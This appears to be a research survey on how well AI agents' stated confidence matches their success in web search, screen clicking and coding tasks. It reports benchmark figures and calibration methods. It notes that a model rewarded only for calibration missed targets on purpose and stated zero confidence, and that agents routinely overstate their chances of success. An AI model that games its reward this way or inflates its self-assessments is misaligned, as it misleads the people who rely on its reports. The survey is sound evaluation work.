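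Other results in the same paper suggest that noise in the retrieved text is not the main cause. If an agent is overconfident in every group of answers, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the trained search agent, that is about 96% on Natural Questions (43.1% + 52.8%), 97% on HotpotQA and 96% on SimpleQA-verified, a third set of factual questions. In all three tests, the agent searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Xuan and colleagues then ran SimpleQA-verified with a live search service, which they expected to be noisier. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 76.2% and the ECE fell from 61.0% to 21.3%, but average confidence stayed roughly the same, at about 97%. Perhaps any search result raises the agent's confidence, but noisier results did not make it noticeably more confident.

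The pilot's measure also covers only wrong answers, and overall calibration may have improved. Answering from memory, the model got 15.5% of Natural Questions right. If it was as confident in all its answers as in the wrong ones in the table, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 72 percentage points from memory and about 53 points with search and training. Users get more right answers with search and training, but the model is even more confident in its remaining mistakes.

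The pilot's largest limitation is that it tested only one small model. Xuan and colleagues later trained two more search agents, one of them built on Qwen3-4B, a newer model of nearly the same size. Unlike the pilot model's confidence, this agent's confidence varied between datasets. By the same calculation, it averaged about 91% on Natural Questions and 71% on SimpleQA-verified. Xuan and colleagues tested nothing above 7 billion parameters and say that they do not know how the effect changes with scale. After the pilot, they also trained agents with rewards for calibration as a remedy.

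### Copied text as another source of confidence

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) studied a more mechanical way that search can inflate a model's confidence, as measured by token probabilities rather than stated scores. When the model copies a name from a page in its context, it assigns the copied tokens a high probability. That probability reflects how predictable the copying was, and a wrong name is as easy to copy as the right one.

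The search agent Tongyi-DeepResearch copied heavily from the documents it retrieved when tested on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. In the median run, 93% of the content tokens also appeared in the retrieved documents. Average token confidence on questions the agent never answered correctly was still 87% of its highest level. Removing the documents from the context lowered the probabilities of copied tokens about twice as much as those of other tokens, which supports copying as the proposed cause of the high confidence.

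Copying explains only part of the problem. When Kook and colleagues excluded the copied tokens from the calculation, the scores of different attempts at a question spread out again but were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A count of how much of the final answer's wording appeared in a single retrieved document separated them better than token confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.908 against 0.837. The search record therefore contained evidence about correctness that the token probabilities did not capture.

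### Stronger models and better retrieval

Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) conclude from the 289 Chinese questions in *BrowseComp-ZH* that adding search makes calibration worse. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, whose calibration error rose from 59% without search to 65% with it. But its accuracy fell by far more, from 23.2% to 7.6%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence also fell, from about 82% to 73%, but by less than its accuracy.

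The rest of the results also show no general penalty for search. The nine search products had an average calibration error of 49%, compared with 67% for the 15 models without browsing. OpenAI's Deep Research had the lowest error of all, at 9%, and the highest accuracy, at 42.9%. These systems run on different models, so comparing the averages doesn't isolate the effect of search. The grading prompt also entered 100% whenever a response contained no confidence score, so a system that omitted scores could look overconfident without having stated high confidence.

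*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) allows a more controlled comparison because every agent searches the same fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The collection covers 830 BrowseComp questions and includes the evidence for each answer, along with many misleading pages. Each agent used different retrievers, the programs that choose which documents to show. BM25 matches words, while the stronger Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to compare meanings. Each table cell gives the result with BM25, then with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

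| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0% → 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% → 33.0% | 29.3% → 21.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7% → 42.9% | 46.5% → 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% → 36.8% | 29.8% → 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0% → 12.8% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6% → 16.8% |
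| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5% → 9.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% → 10.4% | 57.4% → 59.8% |

Better retrieval raised accuracy for every model and lowered calibration error for all but two of the nine, o3 and Qwen3-32B. The two most accurate models, GPT-5 and o3, were also among the best calibrated, but accuracy explains only part of the differences in calibration. With BM25, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were about equally accurate, yet their calibration errors were 69% and 22%. Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. GPT-5's error of 9% could be either. GPT-4.1 must have been overconfident, because its accuracy was 15% and confidence cannot be 69 points below that.

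GPT-4.1's stated confidence did not fall enough when it was missing evidence. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the relevant documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its mistakes when searching with BM25 came from not finding those documents. Letting it open whole documents instead of reading only the first 512 tokens of each raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, but its calibration error barely changed, from 54.7% to 54.3%, apparently because its confidence rose about as much as its accuracy.

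More reasoning did not reliably reduce calibration error either. Chen and colleagues report that the error tends to fall as a model reasons longer. With BM25, the error of gpt-oss-20b did fall, from 41% at low effort to 33% at high effort, but that of the larger gpt-oss-120b rose from 44% to 46%, even though its accuracy tripled.

Later entries in the benchmark's public results table, which Tevatron hosts, also show that calibration and accuracy do not always improve together. With BM25, GLM-4.6 had an accuracy of 27.7% and a calibration error of 37.1%. Its successor, GLM-4.7, was modestly more accurate, at 33.3%, but its calibration error was less than half as large, at 16.9%. A system built on GPT-5-mini reached 80% accuracy with an error of 18.8%, while one built on GPT-5 had a slightly lower accuracy, 78.4%, and a much lower error, 7.9%. SearchAgent-Zero, an agent with 8 billion parameters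 added in February 2026, had an error of 58%.

### Models from 2026 on harder questions

BrowseComp has become too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on it rose above 90% between August 2025 and May 2026. At that level, even an agent that always stated 100% confidence would be overconfident by less than ten points. Zhao and colleagues therefore generated 544 harder questions from links between more than 7 million Wikipedia entries and gave them to 11 models with live search.

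Calibration errors were large again. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 34.7%, but it was not the best calibrated, with an error of 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 13.3% and an error of 72%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 31%, with an accuracy of 15.6%. Its average confidence can't have been above 47%, whereas GPT-5.5's may have been as high as 83%. Some models left out the confidence score in some responses, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

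As in *BrowseConf*, the scores were poor as probabilities but still useful for choosing among attempts. Zhao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16 times on each question. A single attempt was right 9.3% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence score raised accuracy to 24.6%, more than either form of voting did. At least one of the 16 answers was right on 38.3% of the questions.

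The way researchers choose questions can make agents look overconfident. Zhao and colleagues removed questions that an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly answered correctly, and Zhou and colleagues had writers revise questions that two models solved easily. Suppose an agent is perfectly calibrated on ordinary questions, so that when it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, 80 are right. If a tester keeps all 20 failures but only 20 of the successes, the agent's accuracy drops to 50% while its confidence stays at 80%. The real effect is probably weaker because researchers test different models from the ones they filter with, though different models are likely to struggle with many of the same questions. Some answers marked wrong may also be right. For 29% of the questions in *LoHoSearch*, reviewers could not rule out another valid answer, although they found none. These tests show that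 agents don't lower their confidence enough on very hard questions, but they can't measure how overconfident an agent is on everyday searches.

### From answers to actions

A search agent's accuracy can limit how often actions based on its answers succeed. In *BrowseConf*, answers with confidence scores from 90 to 94 were right at most 53% of the time. If an agent made a purchase based on each of these answers, and a purchase was good only when the answer was right, at most 53% of its purchases would be good on questions of that difficulty.

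The score does not set a lower limit on an agent's success at tasks such as shopping. An agent may be right that a pair of sneakers is waterproof and still choose the wrong size, misread the price or click the wrong button. The test questions also have one intended answer, while a shopper's request may be ambiguous. The version of *BrowseConf* that Ou and colleagues published in 2026 lists its restriction to information-seeking tasks as a limitation.

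Retrying is also much safer for answers than for purchases, where a confidence score is useful only if it comes before the agent buys. One way to get earlier scores from a search agent, used in *DualStake* (2026), is to ask for its confidence after each retrieval as well as after the answer. The last score before the answer and the score after it are based on the same evidence, so comparing them can show whether giving the answer changes the model's confidence.

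Committing to an action may raise an agent's stated confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that three ways of prompting agents for confidence all produced scores above their success rates, although the scores were useful for ranking. The paper suggests, as an interpretation of these results, that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticizing it. Asking an agent for a score just before and just after it clicks Buy would test this directly.

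Shopping sites combine the kinds of feedback that Xuan and colleagues associate with code and with search. A site will reject an expired card, much as an interpreter reports an error, but it will accept an order for the wrong shoes. If their explanation is right, a confirmation page could make an agent more confident in a bad purchase, even though the page shows only that the order went through.

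## Controlled measurement: confidence in a single click

An agent that works from screenshots has to turn each decision into a point on the screen, a step researchers call grounding. To press "Pay", for example, its model outputs two coordinates and the browser software clicks there. An agent that reads a page's code can avoid much of this problem by picking a button by its label. Testers can study grounding one click at a time by giving the model a screenshot and an instruction, such as to click "Done". They count the click as correct if it lands inside a box that annotators drew around the button.

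### What lies under a wrong click

*ConClick* (2026) points out that accuracy scores count a click on an empty part of the page the same as a click on the wrong button. The first may change nothing, while the second may submit a payment when the user only wanted to review an invoice. Across 50 combinations of model and test, 64% to 95% of wrong clicks landed on another element. Random clicks on the same screens would have done so less than half the time, so in most cases the model had picked another target.

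*SHIELDA* (2025) describes a shopping example with GPT-4V, an older model. The agent was supposed to open a product category by clicking its picture, but it clicked a nearby "favorite" icon instead and never recovered.

A model can also describe the right target and still miss it. In an example from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), the model correctly wrote that "Notifications" was in the left sidebar, between two other entries, but gave coordinates that pointed somewhere else. Someone checking only the model's reasoning would have had no reason to doubt the click.

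### Accuracy and stated confidence across seven models

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of estimating whether a click is right. Its benchmark, ARGUS, applies 27 methods to four open models and eight methods to three closed models, whose internals and token probabilities are unavailable. The benchmark uses four sets of screenshots. ScreenSpot-v2 has ordinary phone, web and desktop screens and is the closest of the four to everyday web use. ScreenSpot-Pro shows dense professional software at high resolution, and OSWorld-G and UI-Vision cover desktop programs. The table gives the share of clicks that hit their target.

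| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3% | 27.4% | 34.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92.7% | 44.7% | 53.5% | 28.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 87.8% | 40.7% | 51.3% | 21.4% |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 95.5% | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 34.1% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 44.4% |

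The closed models can do better than they did in ARGUS, which allowed one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.4 reaches 85.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it can repeatedly crop and enlarge the image. Sonnet worked from reduced screenshots because of a limit on image size. Gemini mixed two coordinate formats in about 10% of the replies that contained a click, and the software rejected those replies.

Stated confidence separated right clicks from wrong ones very well in some cases and not at all in others. These are the AUROCs when the closed models gave a confidence score in a single step:

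| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.556 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.524 | 0.695 | 0.478 | 0.516 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.966 | 0.817 | 0.880 | 0.636 |

Sonnet's 0.478 on OSWorld-G is no better than chance. Gemini's 0.966 on ScreenSpot-v2 comes from confidence scores that fall into two groups. Its confidence was about 94% for 125 clicks, 95% of which were right, and zero for another 148, 2% of which were right.

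Kumar and colleagues conclude that this signal is genuine, but it may instead reflect formatting errors. Gemini missed more than half the targets on a test where far smaller models hit about 90%, and across the benchmark it left out the confidence score in roughly half its calls. If many of the 148 failures were malformed replies that the software treated as zero confidence, the AUROC would mainly measure whether Gemini followed the format. Kumar and colleagues report that they recorded missing scores as missing, but 273 of the 300 test items have a score, which is hard to explain unless Gemini omitted far fewer scores on this dataset.

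Gemini also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of closed models. The closed models' average AUROC for stated confidence was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the two general-purpose open models and 0.54 for the two that specialize in clicking. Without Gemini, their average drops to 0.61.

### Whether the best method carries over

For open models, the most reliable methods read the model's internal activations, mostly with small trained probes. These methods were best in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. For closed models, stated confidence was best in six of the 12 combinations, and the share of repeated clicks that landed within 50 pixels of the first was best in the other six.

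To see whether a developer could test the methods once and reuse the best one, Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC for each combination of model and dataset and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Among the open models, the correlation averaged 0.705 over all 120 pairs of combinations. It was 0.79 when only the dataset changed and 0.69 when only the model changed.

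The ranking of confidence methods on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, barely predicted their ranking on closed models. The correlation averaged 0.08 and ranged from −0.76 to 0.88 on the same datasets, using the eight methods available for both. The shorter list of methods doesn't explain the drop, because the open models still averaged 0.62 among themselves with the same eight. The uncertainty is wide with 12 pairs (the 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.37), but a developer who uses a closed model should still test confidence methods on that model.

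### SafeGround: click ten times, then decide

If a model is unsure where the Pay button is, repeated attempts should land in different places. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, turned this idea into a rule for when to click. The model locates the target ten times, with some randomness, before anything happens on the screen. Software then groups neighboring patches of the screen that drew many attempts into regions, and scores each region by how densely the attempts fell there. Write S₁ and S₂ for the two highest scores and pᵢ for each region's share of the total. Three measures describe the spread:

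- Ambiguity, 1 − (S₁ − S₂)/S₁, is high when the two leading regions are nearly tied.
- Dispersion is the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is high when the attempts are spread evenly over the regions.
- Concentration deficit, 1 − Σpᵢ², is high when no region dominates.

The final score weights the first two measures at 0.2 each and the third at 0.6. If seven attempts land on Pay and three on Save, in regions of equal size, the measures are 0.43, 0.88 and 0.42, and the uncertainty score is 0.51. If nine land on Pay and one on Save, the score is 0.22.

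The user then sets the maximum share of the agent's executed clicks that may be wrong. SafeGround uses a calibration set of screenshots with known targets to test candidate uncertainty thresholds. For each threshold, it counts how many clicks the agent would accept and how many of those are wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so SafeGround computes an upper limit on the true rate with the Clopper–Pearson formula, an exact confidence bound for a proportion. If 20 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, the true rate is below about 28% with 95% confidence. If 200 of 1,000 are wrong, the limit is about 22%. SafeGround picks the loosest threshold whose upper limit is within the user's tolerance. Clicks with uncertainty above that threshold are passed to a stronger model or not made.

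Strictly, the formula's 95% guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance. Choosing the loosest threshold that passes on the same data weakens the guarantee somewhat. Error rates still stayed below the chosen limits in the experiments, which tested six open models on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Those limits were loose. The strictest in the main results allowed 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong, and for one model, GTA1-7B, no threshold met a limit below 46%. The earlier example of a 500-dollar flight booking required an error rate of at most 0.4%. SafeGround cannot reach such a rate here because some wrong clicks are as tightly clustered as right ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82.

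The open model Holo1.5-7B hit 52.4% of targets alone, and Gemini 3 Pro hit 53.3%. When Gemini took the clicks that Holo1.5 was unsure about, together they hit 58.7%, presumably because the two models miss different targets. The method requires ten runs of the model for every click. Wang and colleagues found that five runs worked somewhat worse and 15 hardly better.

### HyperClick: train the model to state its confidence

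HyperClick moves the cost from use to training. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to output a confidence score with each click. They rewarded hitting the target, following the output format, and giving a confidence close to a value that depends on where the click lands. This value is zero outside the target's box. Inside, it is

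C = exp(−½ [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²]),

where dx and dy are the distances from the center and σx and σy are a quarter of the box's width and height. On a button 80 pixels wide, a click in the exact center should get a confidence of 1. A click 20 pixels to the side should get 0.61, and one at the edge should get 0.14.

Training must also reward accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only confidence that matched the result, accuracy fell to 2.1%, because a model can earn the full reward by missing on purpose and stating zero confidence.

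On ScreenSpot-Pro, HyperClick-7B had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.249, compared with 0.481 to 0.631 for three models without this training. The model it was built on, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had an error of 0.631. If both models were overconfident throughout, roughly half of the improvement between them came from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence. Accuracy rose 21 points, from 26.8% to 48.2%. Average confidence, estimated by adding the calibration error to accuracy, fell about 17 points, from about 90% to 73%.

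Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training target isn't a probability of success. A click near the edge of a button works as well as one in the center but has a lower target value. If a model's clicks were always right but scattered evenly over their buttons, the target values would average only 36%. The scores also vary somewhat when the model is asked repeatedly about the same click. With some randomness in its answers, the researchers measured a variance of about 0.02, which is a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

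Training used 16 high-end Nvidia H100 processors and 50,000 examples, and it requires access to the model's weights. The trained model states its confidence in the same reply as the click.

### Place-aware coordinate entropy: read the digits

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, found a useful signal of confidence that requires neither repeated clicks nor training. Many models write a coordinate one digit at a time and assign a probability to each possible digit. Doubt about the first digit matters much more than doubt about the last, because 502 and 602 may be on different buttons, while 502 and 508 are probably on the same one.

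The method measures doubt about each digit by its entropy, H. This is 0 when one digit has all the probability and about 2.3 when all ten are equally likely. It then weights the digits by their place value. For one three-digit coordinate,

uncertainty = (100 × H_hundreds + 10 × H_tens + H_units) / 111.

Two clicks by the model EvoCUA-8B in a statistics program show the effect. The correct click had an entropy of 0.19 in the hundreds digit and 2.29 in the units digit, while the incorrect click had 2.06 in the hundreds and 0.27 in the units. A plain average over the digits makes the correct click look more uncertain, with an entropy of 1.41 against 0.92 for the incorrect one. Weighting the digits by place value reverses the order, giving 0.35 for the correct click and 1.90 for the incorrect one. When asked whether its click was correct, the model gave "true" a probability of 0.98 both times.

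On ScreenSpot-Pro, the method's AUROC was 0.79 to 0.90 for the three main models. SafeGround's combined score reached 0.68 to 0.80 on the same clicks, using about ten times as much computation. A stated confidence from 1 to 10 scored 0.40 to 0.46, which is worse than chance. Most of the gain came from using only the coordinate digits, since an unweighted average over them scored 0.76 to 0.88. Averaging over the whole reply can hide uncertainty about those digits. MAI-UI-8B's average token probability was 94% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 95% on ScreenSpot-v2, but its accuracy was 49% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 95% on ScreenSpot-v2.

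How much it helps to skip low-confidence clicks depends on how often the model misses to begin with. If EvoCUA-8B skips the 30% of clicks with the lowest confidence, it avoids 56% of its wrong clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro. But its accuracy without skipping is only 35%, so about 41% of the clicks it still makes are wrong. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, skipping 30% avoids 72% of wrong clicks, and about 4% of the remaining clicks are wrong.

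The method adds negligible computation, but it requires a model that writes each digit separately on a fixed scale. It also requires token probabilities, which rules out the three closed models in ARGUS. The result is a ranking score, and a developer would need calibration data to convert it into a probability.

### Conformal click regions

A different approach is to draw a region around the click that probably contains the target. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the size of the region from past errors.

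Suppose a tester records nine clicks that missed the center of their targets by 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 40 and 600 pixels. If the next click comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the ten. It therefore has a 90% chance of not being the largest, so a disk of radius 600 pixels around the click will contain the target's center at least 90% of the time. For 80%, a radius of 40 pixels is enough. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but a few bad misses can make the disk huge.

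In ARGUS, the open models needed disks with radii of 132 to 269 pixels for 90% coverage on ScreenSpot-v2, and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. Even the smallest ScreenSpot-Pro disk spans about three quarters of the height of a 4K screen and could contain dozens of buttons. Shrinking the disk when a separate uncertainty score is low helps somewhat. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G, this cut the average radius from 743 to 481 pixels.

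The guarantee fails when new clicks differ systematically from the calibration clicks. A redesigned shop, an updated model or a different screen size could cause such a difference. The agent's own actions could too, because each click helps determine which page comes next. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Gemini's disks covered 88.4% of targets instead of the intended 90%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a mismatch between the calibration and test calls. SafeGround's threshold depends on a similar assumption that new clicks resemble the calibration clicks.

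Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all clicks. The disks could cover nearly every large button but far fewer small icons and still cover 90% of targets overall. A click can also be wrong when its disk covers the target, because the click itself may land on a neighboring element.

### What single-click tests leave out

These tests end at the click, so they don't measure whether an agent notices and corrects a mistake. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use materials-science software, reports that at least one click hit the wrong place in about 30% of the runs inspected. The agent corrected itself in half of these runs and never recovered in the rest. In one run, it kept clicking similar-looking toolbar icons, each of which opened another data grid, until it ran out of steps.

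Zhang and colleagues also did not extend HyperClick to planning, although they consider reliable planning even more important for the success of a task. Confidence in each click does not measure confidence in the plan, and, as with other steps, the click confidences cannot simply be multiplied to get confidence in the whole task.

Test instructions usually assume that the target exists, but a real page may not contain it, and a prompt's wording can lead a model to guess. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that asks a model for a point and a confidence from 0 to 1, and tells it to give its best guess if it finds any plausible match. A more cautious second pass allows the answer that the target is absent, and another model checks uncertain points on an enlarged part of the image.

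The instruction also determines whether the agent should click at all. An agent may correctly identify the Buy button with 99% confidence even though the shoes in the cart are the wrong size. A perfect confidence score for the click would not reveal that mistake. Kumar and colleagues advise against automatically approving high-confidence clicks that can't be undone, such as those that make payments or delete files.

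## Controlled measurement: forecasts and progress reports over a whole task

The value of a forecast for the whole task depends on when it is made. A forecast made before the start can keep an agent from taking on a task it will probably fail. One made during the run can stop the agent before it makes a payment. One made afterward can only help the user decide what to check.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines what a forecast at step t should match:

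cₜ ≈ Pr(Y = 1 | hₜ),

where hₜ is everything that has happened so far and Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds. This avoids having to decide whether each step is correct, which is often unclear because several actions may be acceptable.

### Forecasts before and after coding tasks

The most direct test used coding tasks, not web pages. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. An attempt counted as successful if it passed automated tests.

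A second copy of the same model made the forecasts. It could read files but not run the tests. Before the attempt, it received the task description and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it received the record so far. Afterward, it received the task and the finished change, called a patch. Another condition added an instruction to look for bugs in the patch before giving a probability. The table shows the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

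| Model (success rate) | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70% (0.62) | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64% (0.64) | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

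Gemini's forecasts averaged 99% before the work and 77% after it, but it solved only 22% of the tasks. Always forecasting a model's overall success rate would have been more accurate than using the model's own forecasts from before or after the work. For Gemini, that constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17 (lower is better), while the model's own forecasts scored 0.51 at best. The corresponding scores are 0.23 and 0.31 for GPT, and 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude.

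Forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary forecasts made afterward, although the later forecasts drew on more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the model more confident. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the model first forecast a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a setting the patch would need. It raised the forecast to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

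The evidence for this advantage is weak. GPT's AUROC has a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and the intervals for Claude overlap just as much. All three differences favor the early forecasts, but this would happen one time in eight by chance if there were no real advantage. The early forecasts were no better calibrated overall. For example, Gemini's calibration error was 0.77 before the work and 0.66 after.

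### What looking for bugs changes

Asking the model to look for bugs lowered the calibration error for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of each review from 23 cents to 52.

In the clearest example, a patch was supposed to make a book's identifier appear in a library website's search results. An ordinary review gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting review found that later code would still leave the identifier out and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.

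Prompting a model to look for faults could also lower every forecast equally, which improves calibration when most attempts fail but doesn't help identify the bad ones. GPT's forecasts fell almost equally, by about 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones. Rescaling its ordinary forecasts to match known outcomes worked much better, with a calibration error of 0.01. Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones (18 points against 5, and 16 against 8), so they may have found real evidence when they looked for bugs. With 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant.

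A reviewer from another company was not a reliable substitute. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave higher forecasts of success to GPT's patches than to Gemini's, and every combination of reviewer and patch author was overconfident.

### Doubts in the middle of a run

Forecasts fell as the coding tasks went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, ten points below its actual success rate. The drop was mostly uninformative, because forecasts fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. Once the patch was finished, Claude's average forecast was back at 61%, possibly because the final reviewer saw only the patch and not the difficulties in producing it.

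Search agents behaved differently in Li, Yu and colleagues' *Last Step Matters* (2026). Five open-weight models gave a confidence score at every step while searching the live web for answers to BrowseComp questions, their Chinese counterparts and a set of expert-level questions. Halfway through the longer runs, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded. The halfway scores were also poor at distinguishing runs that succeeded from runs that failed, with an average AUROC of about 0.60. At the last step, the average AUROC was 0.85, but the scores were still much too high.

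Li and colleagues attribute much of this late improvement to changes of direction. Their detector found at least one abandoned line of search in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence started at 70%, fell to 55% as it tried different searches, and ended at 95% after it found the right man. Its early scores were for leads that it later gave up. Confidence had almost no correlation with the final result before the last detected change of direction, and the correlation rose afterward.

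If this explanation is right, early confidence should be more useful in tasks where changing direction is harder. Li and colleagues tested three models on command-line tasks, where an agent's commands can alter files and limit what it can do next. Confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 on these tasks. GLM-4.7 was the only model compared directly on command-line and search tasks. Its confidence during the run was more informative on the command-line tasks, and it changed direction less often.

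It remains unclear what happens when an agent shops. Comparing products resembles search, but filling a cart or submitting a booking changes something, as running a command does. The coding results also disagree, with Kaddour and colleagues' halfway forecasts reaching AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.64. Their forecaster was a separate copy of the model reading a record of the agent's work, whereas Li and colleagues asked the working agent, and the tasks and models also differed.

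### Calibration at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues also asked for a forecast of final success at every step. They treated each step as a checkpoint and paired its forecast with the run's eventual outcome. Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint ECE, is ordinary ECE computed over all these forecast-outcome pairs. A failed run of 50 steps therefore contributes 50 pairs, all with the outcome 0.

The long runs used ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. Two small open models played it, Qwen3.5-9B in 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 416. In a shorter test, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up articles to answer 300 HotpotQA questions, taking at most six steps per question.

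Averaging over all checkpoints can hide serious errors. Suppose agents give 500 forecasts of 70% early in their runs, and 80% of those are followed by success. They give another 100 forecasts of 70% late in their runs, and only 20% of those are. In total, 420 of the 600 forecasts, or 70%, are followed by success. The calibration error for the group is zero, even though the late forecasts are 50 points too high.

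Similarly, on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's average forecast was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A standard correction fitted to all the checkpoints together reduced the overall calibration error from 12.5 points to 2.8, but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

All four combinations of model and task showed overconfidence late in the run. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence went from 12 points too low over the first ten steps to 42 points too high over the last ten, while Llama's went from 30 to 83 points too high. Gemini was overconfident throughout its short HotpotQA runs and more so at the end, though only 13 checkpoints cover the end of those runs.

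An agent can become overconfident in this way without changing its forecast. Runs that succeed quickly never reach step 45, so most runs still going at that point will fail. A forecast that stays at 50% may be accurate at first and far too high later. Llama's forecasts also rose, from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to at least 83% in the last ten.

This also helps explain why Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence while Kaddour and colleagues found late doubt. Kaddour and colleagues asked at fixed percentages of each run, so every checkpoint included every run and had the same success rate. Lin and colleagues grouped forecasts by step number, so finished runs dropped out of the later groups. A monitor for a live agent has to use the step number, because the percentage completed is unknown until the run ends.

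### Why the step number is hard to beat

If long runs usually fail, the step number alone predicts failure. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used only the step number and compared its predictions with the agents' forecasts.

| AUROC on ALFWorld | Agent's forecast | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

Llama's AUROC is well below 0.5, so its forecasts tended to be higher for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. Correcting the scale of the forecasts made both models well calibrated but brought their AUROCs only to about 0.55 and 0.50.

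The result was different on HotpotQA, where most runs were short and similar in length. For Qwen2.5-32B, neither the forecasts nor the step number was clearly better. Gemini's forecasts ranked checkpoints better than the step number did, but were much worse as probabilities. Whether stated confidence adds information therefore depends on the task and model.

The comparison favors the step-number baseline in one respect, because the baseline used the outcomes of other runs and the agents' original forecasts did not. But the baseline gives any two runs at step 20 the same score, so a user can't use it to decide which of them to stop. Its high AUROC comes from separating early checkpoints from late ones. A fairer test of the agents' forecasts would compare only runs at the same step, on tasks of similar difficulty.

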